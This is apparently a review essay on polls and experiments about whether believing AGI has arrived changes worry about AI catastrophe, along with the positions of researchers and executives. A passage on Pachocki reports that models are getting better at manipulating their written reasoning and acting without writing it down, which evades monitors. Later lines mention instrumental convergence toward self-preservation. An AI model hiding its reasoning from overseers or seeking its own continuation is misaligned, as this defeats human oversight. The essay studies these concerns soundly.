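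Bullock and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Their measure of exposure averages how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch things about it. People with more exposure perceived less risk, with a correlation of −0.11, or about 1% of the variation. They also trusted AI a good deal more (0.49). The two surveys were about a month apart, so changes in the technology are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Differences in the questions might, since Bullock and colleagues asked mostly about harm in general and counted watching science fiction films as exposure.

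Morning Consult's explanation is that users worried more because they had more often seen AI make things up. If that's right, regular use made people more afraid by showing them how unreliable AI was, and the belief that it could reach AGI had little to do with it. The weekly users of April 2023 were also unusual, since two in three adults at the time had never used an AI tool. What was true of these early adopters may not be true of the much larger number of people who use AI now.

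### Knowing a lot about AI

Some polls also suggest that people who know more about AI worry more. In *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, Nanji reports on a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults from November and December 2024. Overall, 36% were concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. If that group was a tenth of the sample, its figure would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the 13-point gap is probably real but could be much smaller.

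However, *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, found that self-rated knowledge did not predict concern. It also found no sign that concern jumps or drops above some level of knowledge, though only ten participants called themselves experts. The survey measured concern as an average across 16 issues, including deepfakes, scams and job losses. Knowledge may raise the fear of extinction in particular without changing how people feel about scams, in which case both surveys could be right.

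Earlier research is just as divided. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Oppenlaender and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a series of German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. It also cites a comparison in which graduate students in computing were more confident and positive about AI than the American public.

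One possible reason for the disagreement is that "knowing about AI" covers several kinds of knowledge. A person may know how to train a model, how to use a chatbot well, or what the arguments about extinction are. Even specialists may have one kind of knowledge without the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that the experts least familiar with those ideas were the least worried about a catastrophe. Among the public, people who tell a pollster they know a great deal about AI may include both software developers and people who have watched many hours of videos about extinction.

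We can't use people's use or knowledge of AI to measure whether they believe advanced AI has arrived, because people with one of the three often lack the others. Young Americans are the clearest example. In March 2025, 41% of under-30s told YouGov that they were impressed by advances in AI, compared with 12% of people aged 65 and over, and 15% said they were scared, compared with 26%. Under-30s used AI the most, but few of them said that it had overtaken people. If we treated heavy use as a sign of belief in arrival, we would count many of them as believers, and their low level of fear would wrongly suggest that belief is reassuring.

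### Hopeful and fearful believers

Both sets of results could be right if the people who expect the most from AI are themselves divided. A survey in Sweden found such a division, although its questions were about the future. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of adults and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024, a response rate of about 25%. People said whether they thought AI would lead to each of several outcomes, including major medical breakthroughs, mass unemployment and superintelligent machines beyond human control.

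Fors Connolly and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their combined answers to several questions. They settled on three groups, which they call optimists, ambivalents and skeptics. The table gives the estimated chance that a member of each group expects each outcome.

| Expected outcome | Optimists (47% of people) | Ambivalents (42%) | Skeptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
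| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |

The gap between the two large groups was about as wide on uncontrollable superintelligence, which 11% of optimists and 65% of ambivalents expected. But most people in both groups thought AI would transform medicine. So Swedes who think AI will be powerful are split almost evenly between those who are mostly hopeful and those who expect both great benefits and great harm.

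People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics, but self-rated knowledge did not differ significantly between optimists and ambivalents. So people who say they know about AI tend to expect more from it, but we can't tell from their knowledge whether they expect it to go well. This would help explain why studies of knowledge and worry have found conflicting results. Between optimists and ambivalents, more educated people leaned towards optimism.

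The Swedish data can't show how people who think AGI has arrived fit into these groups. Fors Connolly and colleagues left the question about human-level AI out of the sorting because they saw it as neither good nor bad. Also, while 28% of respondents expected AI to do all types of jobs as well as humans someday, fewer than 1% expected this within a year.

Oddly, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that could do every job. At least one in twenty Swedes must therefore think that AI will escape human control without ever matching humans at every job, so their fear of AI doesn't depend on AGI.

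The Swedish data contain one hint that people who expect human-level AI soon also expect danger soon. Among people who gave a date for both, the correlation between when they expected AI to do all jobs and when they expected uncontrollable superintelligence was 0.70, the highest of any pair of outcomes in the survey. Some of this reflects a general tendency to expect everything early or everything late, because the dates for all the other pairs were also correlated, at between 0.37 and 0.59. The figure also excludes everyone who thought either outcome would never happen. Still, few of the people who gave both dates seem to expect human-level AI soon but a loss of control only in the distant future.

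A divided group of believers could mislead a pollster. Suppose that 200 people in a sample of 1,000 think AGI has arrived. Half of them are enthusiastic about using AI, and 30% of this half are worried about a catastrophe. The other half are alarmed that AGI has arrived, and 70% of them are worried. In total, 100 of the 200 believers are worried, or 50%. If 50% of the 800 non-believers are also worried, the pollster finds no difference and concludes that believing AGI has arrived doesn't matter. But the share who are worried is 20 points lower among the enthusiasts than among non-believers, and 20 points higher among the alarmed.

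The result also depends on who is in the sample. If three-quarters of the believers were enthusiasts, 40% of believers would be worried and belief would seem to reduce worry, but if three-quarters were alarmed, 60% would be worried and belief would seem to increase it. Two honest pollsters could reach opposite conclusions because one recruited more enthusiasts, or because one ran the poll after a month of alarming news had convinced more of the alarmed that advanced AI had arrived.

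A pollster could look for the two types by reporting how many people gave each answer instead of a single percentage. If believers are divided, unusually many should say "very concerned" and unusually many "not at all concerned", with few in between. Asking believers whether they think AI has goals of its own would help even more.

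## What happens when people are told that powerful AI is near

A better poll could show whether people who think advanced AI has arrived worry more than others, but only an experiment could show whether the belief makes them worry. In the experiment closest to this question, Americans who were told that job-replacing AI would come sooner generally weren't more worried or more supportive of new policies than those given a later date. Other experimenters have raised or lowered people's fear of AI, but none seems to have told participants that AGI already exists.

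### One forecast with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given for this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated their worry about job loss. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

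Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, report that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of those three policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but no more supportive of the policies. People's concern therefore seems to have depended more on reading that AI would take jobs than on reading when it would happen.

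Press accounts conflict on how the timelines affected worry. UC Merced, in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), wrote that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog, in *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, reported that the 2060 text produced more worry than the 2026 one.

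Even if only the 2060 text had a significant effect, that wouldn't show that it worried people more than the 2026 text did. Suppose the 2060 text raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 text raised it by 5, and that any gap under 5.6 points could easily be chance. Only the 2060 text would then have a significant effect, but the one-point difference between the two texts could easily be chance.

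Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. A nurse who read in March 2024 that a machine could replace her in about two years might not have believed it. According to UC Merced, the texts did little to change when people expected jobs to disappear. If readers didn't believe the texts, the experiment can't show how they would have responded if they had.

Suppose a text convinces one in five readers that powerful AI is near, and being convinced makes a person 20 percentage points more likely to worry. That would be a large effect of belief, but the share of all readers who worry would rise by only 4 points, because four in five didn't change their minds.

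### What the experiment could have missed

Menon and Zhang's sample was probably too small to detect a 4-point rise. If they divided it evenly, each group had about 610 people. Suppose, for example, that half the control group supports a basic income. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two groups varies by chance, is then √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610), or about 2.9 percentage points.

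A gap is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 5.6 points. But if the true gap were exactly 5.6 points, the measured gap would fall below that by chance half the time. To have the usual target of an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points. For answers on a scale instead of yes or no, the equivalent is about 0.16 standard deviations.

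The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a single text doesn't raise support for a policy from 50% to 60%, but weak evidence against a rise from 50% to 54%. Combining the three forecast groups compares about 1,830 people with 610, which lowers the detectable gap slightly, to about 6.5 points. This may partly explain why an effect on worry appeared in the combined groups.

Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs rather than catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to take over office work by 2030 may not see that as a threat to human survival, so even a perfectly precise result wouldn't show whether believing that powerful AI is near makes people more afraid of extinction.

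### Warnings of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked people about catastrophe. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

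Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. But headlines about extinction did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31, only about 3% of the range, and the increase was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

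A few headlines can make people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, which isn't quite the same as expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, but came to think that this wording mixed up several judgments. In the third experiment they therefore also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. People in all the groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about the same, which suggests that some of them weren't using the scale to compare the two kinds of harm.

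Some campaigners conclude that warnings about extinction are the wrong way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. These harms are near in the sense that they could affect the reader's own life. Menon and Zhang's 2026 text described a harm that was near in time, but it may not have felt personal to people who thought their jobs were safe.

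Longer arguments may have more effect than headlines, at least on people who choose to hear them. The March 2026 event at Harvard began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey before and after the event. Roughly half of the 89 worked outside academia, and only four were undergraduates.

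*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points, but this exaggerates the change, because respondents chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move in large steps. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

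People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This may be because the experts already knew the arguments. But people reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so those who had changed their minds might have decided they hadn't known much before.

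The event had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker after an hour-long talk. Soares and Kestin acknowledge this problem in their own write-up of the survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the true change was smaller. The talk was also about what future superintelligence might do, so the results don't show how people react to hearing that AGI is already here.

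### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, let people see what AI could do rather than telling them it was dangerous, and those people became less afraid. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three tasks: improve a rude email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two essays on basic income was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 of the adults, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

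| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% agree | 38.6% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% agree | 58.3% |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% agree | 70.5% |
| Products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% agree | 56.4% |
| AI or other technology will replace my job within five years | 19.1% think it likely | 16.4% |

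All of these gaps are statistically significant except the last, on job loss. The share who saw a threat to humanity fell by 10.2 points, more than the roughly 8 points Menon and Zhang needed to detect an effect reliably. The fall also fits the affect heuristic, since the great majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful.

Support for limits on AI fell by nearly as much as fear, but support for government-provided training for workers was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale among people who had used ChatGPT. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but worried about people who would adapt less well. If so, making people less afraid of AI might weaken support for safety rules but not for government action in general.

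This is the best experimental evidence that familiarity with capable AI reassures people. But Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone thought ChatGPT matched a human, so we can't tell whether believing that advanced AI had arrived played any part. A person may come away thinking that AI is just a handy tool.

The comparison group is also a weakness, because telling people not to use a tool might make them suspicious of it. If so, some of the gap would come from people without ChatGPT becoming warier. Haslberger and colleagues tried a third group that heard nothing about AI, but dropped it because its answers were worse and many members used ChatGPT anyway.

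The participants were also unusual. All had ChatGPT accounts, about two-thirds were men, and nearly four in five had a degree. But only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23% said they never used it.

Repeating the study today might give a different result. The ChatGPT of July 2023 could fix an email but couldn't do a day's work unaided, and watching an AI do most of one's job might be much less reassuring. *Does AI change what people expect from government* (University of St.Gallen) cautions that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used by companies. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

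### Facts and speeches about automation

Experimenters have also given people information about automation, with mixed effects on policy preferences. Haslberger and colleagues describe studies from 2022 in which Baobao Zhang told people about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. This changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. Aina Gallego and colleagues found that, among respondents in Spain, such information raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating people who lose out.

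Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, did find that telling US workers the probability of job loss in particular occupations changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. The specificity of the information probably doesn't explain this effect by itself, because Zhang's information was also job-specific and didn't change policy preferences.

The largest of these experiments found the clearest effect on demand for government action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points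 and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Sample size may explain part of the contrast with Menon and Zhang. If the three statements went to equal groups, Battiston and colleagues had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 3.5 points. Menon and Zhang had only 610 people per group and would have missed an effect of 6.7 points about one time in three.

The texts also differed. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, then promised policies to protect workers, so readers may have been responding to the promise as much as to the prediction. A forecast that AI will arrive in 2026 does not suggest what the government should do.

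The effect was also much less clear when Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. So a text can convince people that politicians should act without convincing them which policies to choose. Menon and Zhang asked only about particular policies, which could be another reason they found no effect.

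Few people acted on their opinions. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents real petitions on Change.org, and almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed. Any experiment that asks people whether they support AI safety rules may similarly overstate what they would do to support them.

### Telling people that AGI already exists

None of these experimenters told people that AGI has arrived. Menon and Zhang varied what they told people about when AI would come, while Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues, varied what they said it might do. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to be told that AGI has arrived.

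*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a similar experiment. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Their support for the project was about one point higher on a five-point scale when the company had safeguards than when it had none. But everyone imagined holding this belief, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt about the project without it.

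Researchers could test the effect of believing that AGI has arrived without deceiving anyone, because experts disagree about whether it has. One group could read that AGI already exists, as Chen and co-authors argued in *Nature*. A second could read other experts' view that it is still years away, and a third could read no verdict. All three texts should define AGI the same way and describe the same abilities in the same tone. Otherwise, readers of the first text might worry more only because it made AI sound more powerful.

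The researchers would then ask people how likely and how severe they think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them, and which safety rules they support. The last question should be whether they think AGI exists, to see if the text convinced anyone. Asking this earlier could influence the other answers. Before handing out the texts, the researchers should record how people feel about AI, to check whether enthusiasts and everyone else react in opposite ways.

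Such an experiment would have to be large. If the text convinced one in five readers, and being convinced raised a person's chance of worrying by 20 percentage points, the gap between the two groups would be 4 points, as in the earlier example. Detecting that gap with 80% power would require about 2,450 people per group, roughly as many as Menon and Zhang had in total. It would take almost 20,000 people in total to test whether news of AI's arrival raises the share who worry by 4 points more when the text describes an AI with its own goals than when it describes an oracle.

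Finding a more convincing text first would be cheaper. If a text persuaded two in five readers instead of one in five, the expected gap would double to 8 points, and about 610 people per group would be enough.

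## What AI researchers and company leaders believe about arrival and danger

No experiment has yet tested whether news of AGI's arrival frightens people. But researchers and executives have publicly argued about whether it has arrived, and many of them also discuss how dangerous AI is. These arguments show what informed people think follows from arrival, but not how common each view is, because people with no strong opinion rarely publish essays. They often think less follows than the old warnings about AGI would suggest. Several of those who say AGI exists treat it mainly as a problem of design and governance, while some of the strongest warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet.

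### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics in philosophy, computer science and linguistics start from the usual definition of AGI and argue that critics demand more of machines than of people (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They say a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect or master every field, because no person meets those standards, and it needn't work the way a brain does.

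In her University of California account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next level is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and the others think that language models have passed the first two levels and don't need to pass the third, since few humans would.

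They answer each objection by asking whether it would also disqualify a person. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. Language models need far more examples than a child to learn something, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a year. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, which did not diminish his intelligence.

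The four are much less definite about danger. According to Johnson, they call the present moment "remarkable and concerning". They say that a system's growing autonomy doesn't make it more intelligent, but does make responsible design and shared governance urgent. One of them, David Danks, points to systems that can affect the world without a human in between. Another, Leon Bergen, notes that nobody has a detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities, and that this gap becomes more important as the models improve. The risks they see come from autonomy and people's limited understanding of the models, and would exist whether or not anyone used the word AGI.

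They also revive Alan Turing's 1950 description of a "heads in the sand" objection, made by people who deny that machines could think because the consequences would be too dreadful. If people still do this, it could mislead pollsters. If believing in AGI does frighten people, but the most easily frightened refuse to believe in it, the remaining believers would be unusually calm, and pollsters might conclude that belief is reassuring.

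In 2023, when the best models were far weaker, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that generality is what matters, and that models already had it because they could handle almost any topic, many languages and tasks nobody had trained them for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. They said that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "a whole other project".

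Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that AGI poses significant risks, but they wanted people to ask who benefits, who is harmed and how to share the gains fairly. They doubted one of the more frightening scenarios, in which superintelligent abilities suddenly emerge, because the way researchers score a test can make a steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of an answer right to earn a point. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it will score about 33%, and at 95% it will score about 77%.

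This is a good argument against reading too much into test scores, but it is less reassuring about danger, because many harmful tasks work like the five-digit sum. Breaking into a computer network usually takes a series of steps that must all succeed, so steady progress on each step could still produce a sudden jump in what an AI can break into.

### Critics who fear the belief itself

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and the others have lowered the standard for AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which good test results don't demonstrate. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. The birds had acquired a skill, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly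 about anything else.

Their most relevant evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident judgments. Their argument that AI's mathematical proofs are mostly quick recombinations of existing techniques now looks weaker. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proposed proof, and the company's GPT-6 Astra model then formalized and verified it. This doesn't undercut the evidence about confidence, because a model can be very good at mathematics and still be overconfident when judging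 news sources.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people who overestimate AI will give it trust, responsibility and authority that it hasn't earned. They don't mention extinction. Salvaggio (2026) has much the same fear in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He argues that engineers design language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs can't show whether any thought is there. A model that passes the bar exam, for example, behaves as if it knows the law. A lonely person may feel consoled by a chatbot while becoming more isolated. Salvaggio expects the public to take "AGI" to mean a machine that knows what it is talking about, and to trust it when they shouldn't.

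On this view, believing that AGI has arrived makes people feel safer but also makes them less safe. The evidence that it makes them feel safer is mixed. In the AIMS survey, people who saw more of a mind in language models trusted them more, but in the experiment on taking advice they did not.

Philosophers raised a different kind of objection when they discussed the article on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals and pursue them, which would rule out language models. Conner and Chen could agree about what today's models do and how dangerous they are, and still disagree about whether AGI exists.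 The arrival of AGI in Conner's sense would be much worse news than its arrival in Chen's, because Conner's definition requires a system that can form and pursue new goals.

The blog post *Turing cycles* suggests why the public might interpret claims about AGI in the more alarming way, whether or not researchers think it has arrived. Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence and associate it with film robots. A reader who sees the headline of the Chen article may conclude that superintelligence has arrived, which the article never claimed.

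### Four positions

There are four possible positions on arrival and danger: advanced AI has arrived and is dangerous, it has arrived and is manageable, it has not arrived but would be dangerous, or it has not arrived and its danger is overstated. Only some people fit neatly into one of these positions.

Of prominent figures, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to believing that advanced AI has already arrived and is dangerous. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that "machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", though he doesn't declare that AGI exists. He argues that an AI can be very dangerous if it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. He thinks models are already becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems.

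Pachocki also worries that developers are losing their best way of checking on their models. OpenAI looks for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Meanwhile, he expects AI to do more and more of the work of building its successors. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved these problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He admits there is a strong argument against slowing down, which is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

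This reasoning hardly depends on whether AGI has arrived. A reader could accept all of it, become very alarmed, and still tell a pollster that AGI hasn't arrived.

Chen and the others, along with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, belong under "arrived and manageable" because they think AGI is here and call for good governance rather than a halt. Two executives are harder to place. On 3 September 2026, three days before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this wasn't an official declaration that OpenAI had built AGI. But Brockman said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that AGI had arrived. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, reports that Huang credited Astra and mentioned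 the Nvidia hardware used to train it.

AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it. A test might not have settled whether AGI has arrived. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. The announcements show that Brockman and Huang believe AGI has arrived, though both have commercial reasons to say so. They were about progress rather than risk, so they don't show how dangerous either man thinks AGI is.

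The leaders of Google DeepMind are the clearest examples of "not arrived but dangerous". Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimates it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

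Hassabis and Legg both signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2025 their company published a 145-page plan for preventing AI risks serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", including deliberate misuse and AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted this caution with the Trump administration and many industry leaders, who were eager to beat China to AGI. In China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has also argued for putting safety first, in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that ran under the motto "Better slow than sorry". Zeng was talking about superintelligence, so his concern doesn't depend on whether people decide that AGI has arrived.

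Hassabis and Pachocki both expect the next few years to bring the most important AI systems yet, and both want more caution before those systems arrive. They differ mainly in what they would call the systems that already exist.

People who hold the last position, "not arrived and overstated", include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more detailed version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. By calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can control and that it will change society over decades, because businesses and public services adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm.

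Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea that greater intelligence leads to loss of control. They think the risk depends on how much power people give a system, and that people can limit this power through audits, monitoring and restricted access, however intelligent the system is. They take misuse, accidents, inequality and concentrated power seriously, but would rather make society more resilient to these harms than restrict who can build AI. In a companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of ability would trigger sudden effects on society. If that is right, AGI's arrival would not in itself be a reason to worry more or less.

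Pachocki's point about computer security challenges this view, because a criminal can use AI to attack a cautious hospital that hasn't adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. That may well be true in the long run, but it depends on defenders moving quickly, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on institutions moving slowly.

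Gary Marcus and his co-authors don't fit any of the four positions well. They think that AGI hasn't arrived and that people overstate what AI can do, but they consider that overstatement dangerous.

### When distance is the reason for calm

Severin Field's survey of AI specialists, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field also asked about one reason for calm that would be directly undermined by the belief that advanced AI has already arrived.

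Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom responded, and ended up with 111 participants. Most of the people contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also invited around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

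In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the shares add up to 119%. These respondents may expect a catastrophe from people misusing weaker systems, or they may think that other people should worry about AGI but that they don't need to.

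| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
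| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were the most likely to think AGI was within reach of existing methods and the least likely to think the risks were overstated. But every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. People also tend to become safety researchers because they are already worried, so the table can't show that expecting AGI soon made them worried.

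Specialists can be calm about AGI for several reasons, and its arrival would remove only one, the belief that it is far away. Those who think that future AI will be a tool without goals (37% in Field's survey), or that people can always switch it off (35%), could still think so after AGI was announced. Believing that AGI had arrived should therefore raise worry more among the 42% who were calm because it seemed far away than among specialists who were calm for other reasons or already worried.

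The effect might be smaller in practice, because people rarely rely on a single reason. Field found that agreeing that AGI is too far away was highly correlated with other beliefs about it. A researcher who can no longer say that AGI is distant may argue instead that it could be switched off. The strict definition of AGI matters too, because a researcher could accept Chen's claim that language models have reached expert level and still think that an AI better than the best scientists is a long way off. That view is harder to defend now than when Field asked, at least in mathematics.

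Familiarity with AI safety arguments was weakly associated with more concern. One such argument, instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The correlation between knowing this idea and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so the two share about 5% of their variation. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew this idea well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

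Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four texts, including a vivid account by Leopold Aschenbrenner of powerful AI arriving soon and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could reliably detect only a large difference between two texts, of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. It therefore adds little to the larger experiments on the public.

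Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the 42% and the 77% may both be some way from the true figures. Field suspects that people who find AI safety interesting may have been more likely to respond. If so, specialists as a whole are probably less worried than these figures suggest, and more of them may be relying on AGI being far away.

### Researchers and the public on machine experience

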